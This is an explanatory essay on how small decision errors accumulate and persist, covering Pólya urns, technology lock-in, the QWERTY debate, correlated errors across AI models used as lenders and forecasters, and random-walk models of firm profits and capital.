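On average, a draw leaves the share of red balls unchanged. If two of three balls are red, the next draw raises the share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3, which averages 2/3. Across many urns the share therefore averages one half, but in any one urn it usually settles at another value. When errors are independent, the average error shrinks as decisions accumulate, even though the total can drift further from zero. In a single urn, the average error usually persists however many balls are drawn.

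The early draws account for most of the variance in the final share. The first n draws account for n/(n + 2) of it, however many draws follow. That is a third for the first draw alone, 83 percent for the first ten and 98 percent for the first hundred. The colour drawn first ends in the majority three times out of four.

An auditor could not tell from the bank's records that early errors had decided the outcome. The probability of a sequence of draws depends on the number of each colour, not their order, so an urn that settles at 70 percent red produces the same kind of record as a coin with a fixed 70 percent chance of landing red. The auditor might reasonably conclude that the red builder was better. Only someone who could rerun the history, as some experiments on popularity do, would find that the blue builder often wins.

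The effect is weaker when the urn starts with more balls. With 50 of each colour, the final share of either colour has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around one half, compared with 29 points when the urn starts with one of each. Errors therefore matter most when a record is short.

The other change is to also add some balls of the colour that was not drawn, as Bernard Friedman proposed in 1949. The share of red then always returns to one half, however few of these balls are added. Pemantle notes that this surprises people when each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other.

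The return can be extremely slow, though. If each draw adds nine balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the expected deviation from an even split halves only after the number of balls has grown 32-fold. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the number must grow by a factor of about 10^150. So a small pull towards the right level may guarantee eventual recovery but have no practical effect.

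### When one side takes everything

In Pólya's urn, a colour with twice as many balls is twice as likely to be drawn. Real advantages may be weaker or stronger. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) analyses urns in which the chance of drawing a colour depends on a function of its count, such as the count raised to a power g.

If g is below 1, the shares become equal whatever happened early on. If g is 1, they settle at random values. If g is above 1, one colour eventually wins every draw, and which one is random.

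When g = 2, the chance of red after a first red draw is 4/5 instead of 2/3, because the odds are 2² to 1². A second red draw raises the chance to 9/10, and a third raises it to 16/17. In 54 percent of histories, the colour drawn first also wins every later draw.

When g is 2, a small lead matters even in an urn that already holds many balls. A theorem that Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote implies that a lead of 104 balls to 96 gives the leader about an 84 percent chance of eventually taking everything. In Pólya's urn, the same lead gives about a 71 percent chance of ending up with a majority. It would take an unlucky run of wrong loans, rather than a single one, to produce that lead.

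Merit can correct early errors only if the reinforcement is weak enough. Suppose one builder is slightly better, so the same record gives it 10 percent more weight in the draw. If g is 1, the better builder's share eventually approaches 100 percent, but slowly. It would typically have only about 2,000 loans by the time its rival had 1,000. If g is above 1, the worse builder can win permanently. The outcome depends heavily on g, but Gottfried and Grosskinsky point out that researchers can hardly measure such feedback in real markets.

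*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a model of online recommendations with the same distinction. Weak reinforcement balances a user's clicks between two items, whereas strong reinforcement eventually confines the clicks to one item.

### Two technologies compete

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how a market could reach such an outcome even though every buyer chose sensibly. The first version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the model in full.

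Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or technology B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. With equal numbers of users, a buyer's preferred technology is worth $95 more to them than the other. Each existing user adds $10 to a technology's value, perhaps because its makers learn to improve it as more people adopt it.

At first, all buyers follow their own preference, so A's lead over B is a random walk. Once A is ten users ahead, its extra users are worth $100 to a buyer, which outweighs the $95 that a preference for B is worth. From then on, even buyers who prefer B choose A, and A's lead only grows. Arthur called this lock-in. In simulations from *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), feedback between people and language models similarly entrenches false beliefs.

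If A is k users ahead, its chance of winning is (k + 10)/20, and lock-in takes 100 purchases on average from a level start. These are standard results on random walks, which *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) derives. Suppose buyers rely on an AI adviser that mistakenly sends one of them to B while the two technologies are level. B is then one user ahead when A should have been, so A's chance of winning is 45 percent instead of 55. The same mistake after lock-in would have almost no effect.

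In this model, each purchase before lock-in moves the odds by 5 points, whether it comes early or late. Early purchases matter more because later ones may come after the outcome is decided.

Correction is also easier early on. Just after lock-in, a subsidy of a little over $5 would persuade buyers who prefer B to choose it again. By the time A is 100 users ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed $905.

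Arthur's result depends on adoption making a technology more attractive. If adoption has no effect on value, the lead remains a random walk and the market shares still approach one half, as the approval rate did in the bank's case. If adoption makes a technology less attractive, for instance by raising the price of its materials, buyers switch to whichever is behind and the lead stays within fixed limits. Both technologies can also survive if the benefits of adoption level off before either has locked in.

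### Did the wrong keyboard win?

Lock-in would matter most if it left people with a worse option than they could have had. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop an early typewriter from jamming. Employers then bought QWERTY machines, typists learned on them, and other manufacturers copied the layout.

In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that typists were trapped with an inferior keyboard layout, QWERTY. August Dvorak had introduced an alternative in the 1930s, and David repeated a claim that typists who switched to it would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. But few people learned Dvorak's layout because few machines had it, and the shortage of trained typists kept those machines rare. David concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise on the wrong system too early, and that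 separate decisions by buyers and typists had kept it there.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, dispute the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard layout is superior. They traced most claims of its superiority to August Dvorak's own writings. Dvorak, a lieutenant commander, also supervised a US Navy study that seemed to confirm those claims, and Liebowitz and Margolis consider it rigged. Other studies found little or no advantage. Liebowitz and Margolis add that a large employer with many typists could have switched on its own if the gain had been real.

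Their more general objection to Arthur is that anyone who can replace an inferior standard stands to profit. In one of Arthur's numerical examples, the first buyer gets a value of 10 from A and only 4 from B. After 100 adoptions each, A is worth 20 and B 34. Buyers who consider only today's value will always choose A. Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology, but an owner of B could pay early buyers to choose it. On Arthur's figures, this would cost about 63 units in total over the first 20 buyers, after which buyers would choose B without being paid. A's owner could offer discounts too, but would have less to gain.

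The history of videotape seems to support doubts about lock-in. Sony's Beta format had a two-year head start on VHS, but VHS recorded for longer and overtook it, so the early lead evidently did not decide that contest. This is weaker evidence against lock-in in general, because Beta's lead may never have been large enough to outweigh what buyers wanted.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

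- First degree: an early event has a lasting effect, but the result is no worse than the alternatives. Arthur notes that some clocks ran anticlockwise before about 1550, and nobody loses by reading them the other way.
- Second degree: the result turns out to be worse, but nobody could have known this when making the choice, and changing it now would be costly.
- Third degree: the result is worse, and a feasible and worthwhile way to avoid it existed, either then or now.

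They accept that the first two are common. They consider only the third a market failure, and they found no convincing case of it in private markets. Their evidence on keyboards weakens David's claim that QWERTY is worse, but not the claim that a different layout might have won.

For the bank, the urn with two equally good builders is a first-degree case. The town gets the same buildings whichever builder prospers, so its total wealth is no lower. The builder who lost would still have reason to complain, because chance gave a rival the business, but a test of efficiency does not measure that kind of harm.

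When the model favours a worse builder, whether the loss was avoidable in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense depends on the cost of checking. By definition, the bank could have caught the error with a full review of the same facts. But if that review would have cost $300 and prevented an expected loss of $200, skipping it was sensible and the loss was not avoidable in their sense. Self-reinforcement raises the expected loss from an early error, so it may make a review worth its cost.

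A rival bank could also profit by lending to a good builder the first bank had refused, if its own model did not make the same mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident that errors will be corrected outside markets, where nobody may be able to profit from a better arrangement. They make this point about courts in particular, since law develops out of earlier law.

### How noise can turn into bias

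The errors discussed so far are wrong choices, but a lender's opinion of a borrower can also be wrong. The lender revises that opinion as evidence comes in, and it can go wrong in two ways. Wren (2025), in *A Note on Inferential Decisions, Errors and Path-Dependency*, distinguishes the two mathematically for anyone who repeatedly updates a belief about a yes-or-no question.

Suppose the correct starting odds that the florist's business is sound are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. If the bank starts at 2 to 1 but reads all later evidence correctly, its odds will always be half what they should be, so it will always be too pessimistic. This part of the error is a bias with a fixed direction, and its size depends only on the starting mistake and the bank's current belief.

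The other part comes from misjudging the strength of the evidence. Suppose each on-time payment should double the odds and each late payment should divide them by four, but the bank only halves them for a late payment. After six on-time payments and three late ones, the correct odds are back at 4 to 1. A bank that also started at 4 to 1 would now be at 32 to 1, or 97 percent. The error depends on the payment record, since the bank would have made none if all nine payments had been on time.

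The two parts can offset each other. A bank that started at 2 to 1 and made the same mistake about late payments would be at 16 to 1, or 94 percent, which is slightly closer to the correct 80 percent. If the bank had started out too optimistic, the two parts would add up.

The path-dependent part resembles noise, since its direction may vary with the evidence. But Wren shows that it may also grow systematically and eventually keep the same direction, so the decision-maker consistently reacts too little or too much. The bank in the example has this problem because every late payment pushes its error in the florist's favour.

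Wren's result is purely theoretical, and it concerns beliefs that eventually reach the truth. But the loans a bank makes before then remain part of the town's capital. An auditor who finds that a model's errors average zero in its first year cannot assume they will keep doing so. If the errors become consistently positive or consistently negative, they will accumulate as a bias does.

Early errors may have a similar effect within a single task, since *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) found that language models struggle to recover when the first steps of their reasoning are flawed.

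## What changes when one model makes many of the decisions?

The square-root law for accumulated noise assumes that errors are independent. That may be roughly true of a hundred loan officers who each misjudge applicants in their own way. It is less likely when one model scores every applicant, because the model may repeat the same mistake from one applicant to the next.

The error in a single loan decision is the sum of four parts:

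error = b + q + m + u

The overall bias, b, is the same in every decision. The quirk, q, is the same in every decision that feeds one town's capital, but differs between towns. The version error, m, is the same in every decision by one version of the model, and changes when the bank installs the next. The noise, u, is new in each decision. All the parts except the bias average zero, q over towns, m over versions and u over decisions.

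Suppose the noise has a spread s of $1,000, as before, and each of the other parts is typically $10. The table shows what each part adds to the error in one town's capital after n decisions that are split equally among V versions of the model.

| Part of the error | Typical total after n decisions | After 100,000 decisions by 10 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall bias | b × n | $1 million |
| Quirk fixed for the town | q × n | $1 million |
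| Error shared by a version | m × n/√V | $316,000 |
| Independent noise | s × √n | $316,000 |

In any one decision the noise is a hundred times larger than the other parts, but after 100,000 decisions it is no larger than the version error and smaller than the other two.

The quirks and the noise largely cancel across many towns, but the bias and the version error do not. A bad version therefore leaves all the towns with too much business capital at the same time, or all of them with too little.

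### A quirk that always meets the same context

A model's errors can average zero across all contexts and still push a stock steadily in one direction, if the decisions that feed that stock all come from one context. Suppose the bank's model favours applicants who write formally. On average, each decision adds $50 too much to local capital when the applicant writes formally and $50 too little when the applicant writes informally. If the bank has equal numbers of both, an auditor will find no overall bias, even though a town where every applicant writes informally gets $50 too little per decision on average.

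One branch, however, serves a district where all the builders write informally, so every decision there carries the same −$50 push. By the crossover formula, (s/b)², the push outweighs the noise after 400 decisions. After 10,000 decisions it has cost the district $500,000, five times the spread from noise. Another district has a corresponding gain, but these builders don't receive it.

Arcuschin and colleagues found that tone had an effect of 3.3 percentage points in the smaller of two Gemma models. An effect of that size would matter here. A branch whose applicants all wrote informally would approve about 330 fewer of every 10,000 applications than a branch whose equally sound applicants all wrote formally. If the only errors were random, at the rate assumed for the bank's lending desk, the two branches would typically differ by about 35 approvals.

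Priest found a much weaker constant effect of style. In Jev, which returns probabilities, the 36 writing styles accounted for 1.6 percent of the variation between versions of the same complaint, counting only effects that recurred with both models that wrote the versions. Most of that 1.6 percent came from effects that differed from complaint to complaint. Effects that were the same for every complaint, which would consistently shift results for a lender with only one style, accounted for only 0.04 percent.

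Even so, if the remaining variation were independent from one complaint to the next, a push of that size would exceed it after about 2,500 decisions. The estimate's interval runs from zero to 0.11 percent. At the upper end, this would happen after about 900 decisions, and at the lower end there would be no push.

The choice of rewriting model mattered far more than the style. It accounted for 47 percent of the variation, because one model's rewrites shifted all 36 versions of a complaint together. If applicants let an AI assistant write their letters, its wording may therefore trigger different quirks from those their own style would have triggered. It is unclear whether these quirks would push in one direction for a whole town, since the shift could differ between complaints.

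### Ten versions of one model

Suppose the bank uses ten versions of a model in succession, and each makes 10,000 decisions. If all 100,000 errors are independent, their total has a spread of s√100,000, or about 316s.

At the other extreme, each version has one error, drawn independently at release with spread s, and repeats it in all 10,000 of its decisions. The total error across ten versions then has a spread of 10,000 × s√10, or about 31,600s. If s is $1,000, that is $31.6 million instead of $316,000. The errors average zero in both cases, but in the second the town's capital depends on only ten independent draws.

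Real versions fall between these extremes. Let c be the correlation between the errors in any two decisions by the same version, which here is the share of the variance that they have in common. If c is only 0.01, the spread is about 3,180s, ten times the spread with independent errors. Someone comparing a few decisions would not notice a correlation this small.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) provides some evidence that versions differ in this way. Parikh asked 45 models about 20 choices between two defensible options, such as whether to rent or buy a home, phrasing each choice both as a neutral question and as a statement ending in "right?". Compared with the neutral question, the statement raised agreement by 4 percentage points in early GPT models and lowered it by 28 in later ones. The effect went from +7 to −32 points in Claude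 models and from +16 to −11 in Qwen models. If a lender's applicants tended to seek reassurance in this way, upgrading the model could therefore reverse the direction of its error.

The calculation above assumes that each version's error is an independent draw, but the changes followed a trend. Neighbouring versions on a trend resemble each other, so their errors cancel less. If the errors of any two versions had a correlation of 0.5, the ten versions would produce a spread of about 74,000s.

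Some tendencies have the same direction in every model tested. When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", agreement rose above the neutral level in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average. "Maybe" also weakens the statement, which could justify part of the increase. Any part that is an error is part of the overall bias, and upgrading the model or changing supplier would not cancel it.

### How many independent decisions is a model worth?

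Correlation reduces the value of averaging, and a standard formula from survey statistics shows by how much. If n errors each have variance s² and any two have correlation c, the variance of their sum is ns² + n(n − 1)cs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, s²(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. The average of independent errors would have a variance of s² divided by their number, so the correlated errors average out only as well as

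effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. For the 10,000 decisions of one version with c at 0.01, the effective number is 99, and however many more the version makes, it can never exceed 1/c, or 100. In a stock, the spread of the total is ns divided by the square root of the effective number. A low effective number therefore means a large accumulated error.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured such a correlation among copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Ten copies traded on which of two answers to a question was true. They took turns in random order over three rounds, and each saw the current price before betting. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the formula gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent forecasters.

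That figure comes from the formula, so the market's accuracy is a better test. A single copy was right 70.2 percent of the time. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies did no better, at between 66.0 and 69.6 percent. If the 40 copies had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right more than 99 percent of the time.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference training, which steers a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. These figures may be inflated because the questions came from a test built around common misconceptions.

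Making the copies more random lowered the correlation from 0.85 at a low randomness setting to 0.54 at a higher one. This is less of an improvement than it seems, because adding independent noise to every decision lowers the correlation even if the shared error stays the same size. In a stock, the shared error grows fastest.

Noise between runs may account for little of a newer model's error. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 on each question lowered the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, by 6.6 percent. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the noise between them, so that noise made up only about 7 percent of the score. The rest came from errors that all the runs share and the unpredictability of the events. Averaging improved consistency much more. The probabilities of a statement and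 its opposite should add up to 100 percent, and the squared deviation from that total fell by 76 percent.

These correlations are between answers to the same question, whereas a version's 10,000 decisions concern different applicants. A correlation of 0.70 between copies therefore does not mean that c is 0.70 in the version calculation. Copies could agree perfectly about every applicant and still make errors that cancel out across the town. Correlated answers do affect a stock that belongs to one applicant, such as the plumber's own capital, when several models assess that applicant in turn.

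### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A plumber refused by one bank can try another. If five banks each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly refusing the plumber, the chance that all five refuse is about 0.03 percent. If they all use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 20 percent.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this problem in 2021 under the name algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises the 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker separately, yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would. This is because the shared rule's failures coincide, and each bank has no reason to consider the harm to an applicant of being refused everywhere.

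Cohen and colleagues add that giving each bank its own model may not help if the models are trained on the same data. For example, if the shared loan records happen to include no florist who repaid, every model trained on them may reject a creditworthy florist, regardless of the randomness in training. Only more data would reliably prevent this. If the mistake instead comes from the randomness in training, retraining on the same records can produce a model that avoids it.

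*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of whether commercial and open models make the same mistakes. Among 349 models that answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had guessed at random. Among 71 models on another set of 14,042 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. When both models were wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. As models become more accurate, they may therefore make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be more alike.

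Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Not all of these rejections are errors, since an unsuitable applicant should rank low with every firm. Two of the researchers, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, had argued earlier that applicants may gain on average from monoculture, because those who receive several offers can choose between them.

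Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied forecasts instead of test answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model gave probabilities for 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. The three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the formula, while Spiro puts the figure at about 1.3.

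However, the 0.77 correlation overstates how similar the models' mistakes are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who each gave a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads would have identical errors on every toss, and so a correlation of 1, although neither had made a mistake. The correlation might be much lower if errors were measured against the best possible forecast instead.

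The three models' shared lean towards "yes" is more worrying for a stock. On average, Claude's forecasts were 7 percentage points too high, GPT-4o's 12 and Gemini's 14. An error in the same direction across hundreds of different questions is an overall bias, and switching between the three models would at best have reduced it, but not removed it.

Human forecasters who consulted the models might also pick up their errors. Spiro tested this on 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved in the models' direction, but no more than a general movement towards the true outcome would explain. This is weak evidence that forecasters did not pick up the models' errors, because the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models,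 so they had little reason to defer to the models.

The three models in Spiro's study are now old, and results for newer ones vary with the measure:

- Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6. They compared how often two models gave the same wrong answer with what the other models' answers to that question would predict. On a scale where 0 means no excess agreement and 1 the maximum possible, groups of model pairs averaged between about 0.09 and 0.17. The pairs whose writing had the least structure in common were at the low end.
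- In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.94. These are correlations between forecasts, not errors, and good forecasters of the same match ought to agree. But averaging the seven barely improved on a typical member, so they had few separate errors to cancel.
- Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts on 113 questions, and that Grok 4 differed more. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy by itself, yet removing it did the most damage to the best combination of models.
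- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an exception. Over 62 tasks, the deviations of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of a group of weaker models averaged 0.90.

Using several models therefore helps, but less than it would if the models were independent. In the experiment by Begin and colleagues, the correlation between different model families was 0.40, so ten models from different families are worth about 2.2 independent ones, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of one model.

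### Shared mistakes or hard questions?

Models may also fail together simply because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that any measure of monoculture depends on how much agreement the researcher would expect from independent models. The objection carries some weight because Garg also worked on the survey of correlated errors, and Raghavan on the 2021 analysis of monoculture.

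Two models that are each right 70 percent of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 58 percent of questions, if every question is equally hard and their errors are independent. If 70 percent of questions are trivial and 30 percent impossible, the models will be right and wrong on the same questions even if nothing else connects them. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two collections of test answers that Kim and colleagues had used, with a baseline that accounts for each model's ability and each question's difficulty. The correlation beyond the baseline shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

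However, this baseline estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that every model shares looks just like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation almost disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other companies. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect this way when the models are most alike. In the larger collection, models clustered by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture was present there.

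One way around this problem is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this with 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated disagreement among them as a sign of difficulty. Nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average error correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of that gap. With a finer measure of difficulty, and in two further sets of questions, at least 66 percent of the gap remained unexplained. This only partly answers Jo and colleagues, because a question can be hard for language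 models without being hard for people.

The choice of baseline matters less for how errors accumulate in a stock than for judging whether models are too alike. If every model undervalues florists because their seasonal accounts are hard to read, the errors still push florists' capital in the same direction. But the choice of baseline does affect what the bank should do. Switching to another company's model could correct an error peculiar to the first one, but if the accounts are hard for any model to read, the bank needs better information about the florists.

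## Do errors in capital and firm resources persist?

So far, each error in the bank's loans has changed the town's capital by a fixed amount of money. But firms that reinvest their profits grow by a percentage, so an error this year also changes the base from which they grow next year.

Suppose a restaurant chain's capital should grow at a rate g, and the error in period t multiplies the result by 1 + e(t). After n periods, the ratio of the chain's actual capital to the right level is

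(1 + e(1)) × (1 + e(2)) × … × (1 + e(n))

The growth rate g cancels out. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and ln(1 + e) is close to e when e is small. The logarithm of the ratio therefore follows a random walk with a spread of s√n after n periods. Errors of 1 percent per period produce a spread of about 10 percent after 100 periods. After 10,000 periods the logarithm has a spread of 1, so a chain one spread above the typical outcome has 2.7 times the typical capital.

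Growth therefore gives no protection here, as it did when errors had a fixed size.

Percentage errors also leave the typical firm with less than the average across firms. A firm with $100,000 that gains 10 percent and then loses 10 percent ends up with $99,000. Denrell, Fang and Liu explain in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* that a firm that loses 10 percent needs a gain of 11.1 percent to recover.

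Suppose each firm starts with 100 and is equally likely to gain or lose 10 percent in each period. After two periods, the four equally likely outcomes are 121, 99, 99 and 81. The average is still 100, but three firms in four have lost money. After 100 periods, the average is still 100, but the median has fallen to about 61 and 69 percent of firms are below their starting point. The largest tenth of firms own nearly two-fifths of the capital, although no firm was better than the others.

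The median falls by a fraction of about s²/2 per period. With errors of 1 percent, that is only half a percent over 100 periods, so the effect matters mainly for firms whose resources vary widely from period to period.

### How identical firms can seem to differ in skill

Denrell (2004), in *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, showed that luck could keep some firms more profitable than their rivals for years. Researchers in business strategy often attribute such lasting differences to an advantage the firms had from the start. In Denrell's model, the firms start out identical, and their costs then follow random walks. Each firm chooses how much to produce given its rivals' output, and total output determines the price (Cournot competition).

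For example, suppose two equally good brickmakers sell pallets of bricks, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the number of pallets they together sell per day. If a pallet costs $40 to make, each firm sells 20 a day at $60 and earns $400. Then one firm gets a loan by mistake and buys a better kiln, which cuts its cost to $37 a pallet. It now sells 22 pallets a day and its rival sells 19, at a price of $59. It earns $484 and its rival earns $361, so a 7.5 percent cost advantage gives it 34 percent more profit than its rival.

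The firm with lower costs always earns more in this example, and the gap between two random walks is also a random walk. By the arcsine law, the same firm is ahead in all of the first ten years in about 35 percent of histories. If a separate coin toss decided each year's leader, that would happen in 0.2 percent of histories. Among 100 identical firms whose costs follow independent random walks, about 18 would have costs below their common starting level in all ten years.

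An observer would probably credit those 18 with superior skill. Denrell concluded that lasting profitability is not necessarily strong evidence of an underlying difference between firms, but may still persuade people because long leads don't look random to them.

When some firms fail, the survivors look even better. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes a 1991 model by Daniel Levinthal in which a firm's capital follows a random walk and the firm closes when its capital hits a lower limit. The failure rate rises at first, because firms take time to lose their starting capital, and then falls, because the remaining firms tend to have drifted far above the limit. Real failure rates follow this pattern, which researchers have often attributed to older firms having learned more.

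Luck can also take opportunities away from rivals. *Chance and Competitive Advantage* simulates equally capable firms that acquire exclusive rights to product components on turns assigned at random. A turn is worth more early on, when more of the valuable combinations are still available, and the advantage of an early turn grows with the number of competitors.

### Do the records of real firms fit?

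Firms' actual profits seem to persist less than they would under a pure random walk. *Sustained competitive advantage* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2002) examined 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years. Only a very small minority achieved superior performance, and those firms very rarely sustained it for long.

Some firms stay at the top longer than chance would predict. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, compared US companies from 1965 to 2008 with a chance process in which a firm's next rank depends only on its current one. The process produced fewer long-lasting top performers than there actually were, but still enough to fool many observers. *How Long Is Long, and How Short Is Short?* (2006) describes a study that compared market leadership with a random walk. Leaders tended to restore their position after a rival had narrowed the gap,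 but in several industries the data could not rule out a random walk.

Better records of success may not show whether talent or earlier success explains later success. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023), in *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records*, prove that for any model in which talent explains success, there is a path-dependent model that predicts the same histories. Delis and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing applicants on either side of a bank's cutoff, so their study is more direct evidence that a single lending decision can have a lasting effect.

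### How quickly do the gaps close?

High profits attract competitors, who may copy whatever produced the profits. Fama and French, in *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings*, estimated that a firm's profitability moves about 38 percent of the way back to its mean each year, and faster when it is below the mean or far from it. At that average rate, a deviation shrinks by half in about a year and a half, and 9 percent of it is left after five years.

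However, the profits a firm reinvests accumulate in its capital. Suppose an error raises a firm's return by 1 percentage point this year. The excess is 0.62 points next year and 0.38 the year after, and over time it adds up to 1/(1 − 0.62), or about 2.6 points. If the firm reinvests these profits, its capital stays about 2.6 percent higher even after its profitability has returned to normal. Errors in capital can therefore follow a random walk even though errors in profitability fade quickly. This does not happen if the owners take the extra profits out of the firm.

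Depreciation narrows the gap between two firms' stocks of machines if both firms invest the same amount in new ones. *The Role of Competitive Amplification in Explaining Sustained Performance Heterogeneity* (Wibbens, 2021) models what happens when the leader and the follower have different reasons to invest. Two identical firms start with none of a resource that lowers costs, and each can acquire up to ten units of it. Investing raises the chance of gaining a unit, and each unit has roughly a 10 percent chance per year of wearing out. Both firms invest to maximise their long-run value.

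Whether a firm's lead grows or shrinks depends largely on whether the resource is scalable, meaning that the firm can expand output without running out of it, as with a patent or brand but not a factory. With highly scalable resources, the leader's yearly chance of gaining another unit was 1.6 percentage points higher than its rival's for each unit of its lead. The leader's chance was lower than its rival's by 4.6 points per unit of lead with moderately scalable resources and by about 12 with factory-like ones, because the firm that was behind had more to gain from investing.

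Wear also removes about 10 percent of a lead each year. Together, the two effects shrink a lead on average by about 8 percent a year with highly scalable resources and 22 percent with factory-like ones, so the half-lives are roughly eight and three years. Where competition favours the leader, the average lead therefore lasts much longer, but it does not grow without limit.

Wibbens also found that faster depreciation can widen the gap between the leader's and the follower's profits, as a share of total profits. Resources that wear out quickly are expensive to maintain, and the leader has more reason to pay for them. When scalable resources were costly, the follower often stopped investing, which left the leader with a monopoly. These results come from a model of very far-sighted firms, and Wibbens presents them as predictions for others to test.

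A flat tax on capital narrows the dollar gap between two firms but doesn't change the ratio. A 1 percent tax takes $2,000 from a firm with $200,000 and $1,000 from a firm with $100,000. The gap shrinks from $100,000 to $99,000, but the first firm still has twice as much as the second. To reduce that ratio, a government would have to tax the larger firm at a higher rate, or spend the revenue in a way that helps the smaller firm more in proportion to its size.

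Diversification reduces new errors but doesn't correct old ones. If a firm has 100 equal divisions with independent growth errors of 10 percent each, the firm's overall error is 1 percent. This may help explain why larger firms' growth rates vary less. But if one AI model advises every division and the errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the firm's overall error is 3.3 percent.

*StockBench* (2025) is weak evidence that spreading money across more assets may not make an AI investor's returns steadier. Language models traded portfolios of 5, 10, 20 and 30 stocks, three times each. Returns became more variable as the number of stocks rose, whereas diversification should make them less variable. Three repeats are very few, though. Average returns also fell, so the models may have been worse at managing larger portfolios.

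### AI models as investors and lenders

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested whether an irrelevant picture could change an AI model's investment choice. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, each played 100 games of six rounds. In every round, the model looked at one of 691 images and described the memories the image brought to mind. It then chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. The stock had a 75 percent chance of paying out in some games and a 25 percent chance in others, and the model had to work out which from the results of earlier rounds. The instructions stated that the image had nothing to do with the investment.

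The models chose the stock more often with positive-mood images than with negative ones, a difference of 16.8 percentage points. Their estimates of the chance that the stock was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct figure. The images thus affected the models' choices more than their estimates. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models.

A cheerful image leads to more risk-taking and a gloomy one to less, so the direction of the distortion depends on the context. Zheng suggests that such distortions may cancel out across users who provide different contexts, but not when a common interface or prompt gives everyone the same cue. The experiment does not show that the errors accumulate in anyone's capital, because each game ended after six rounds and the next began with an empty chat history.

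If the aim is to maximise expected earnings, the models' choices were also biased towards risk overall. The stock is worth more than the bond on average only if it has more than an 80 percent chance of being good. An investor who chose the stock only in those cases would choose it in about 21 percent of rounds, but the models chose it in 46 percent.

Training can similarly affect every decision a version of a model makes. Zheng trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on positive restaurant reviews and another on negative ones. The first chose the stock 51 percent of the time and the second 42 percent, although the reviews had nothing to do with finance.

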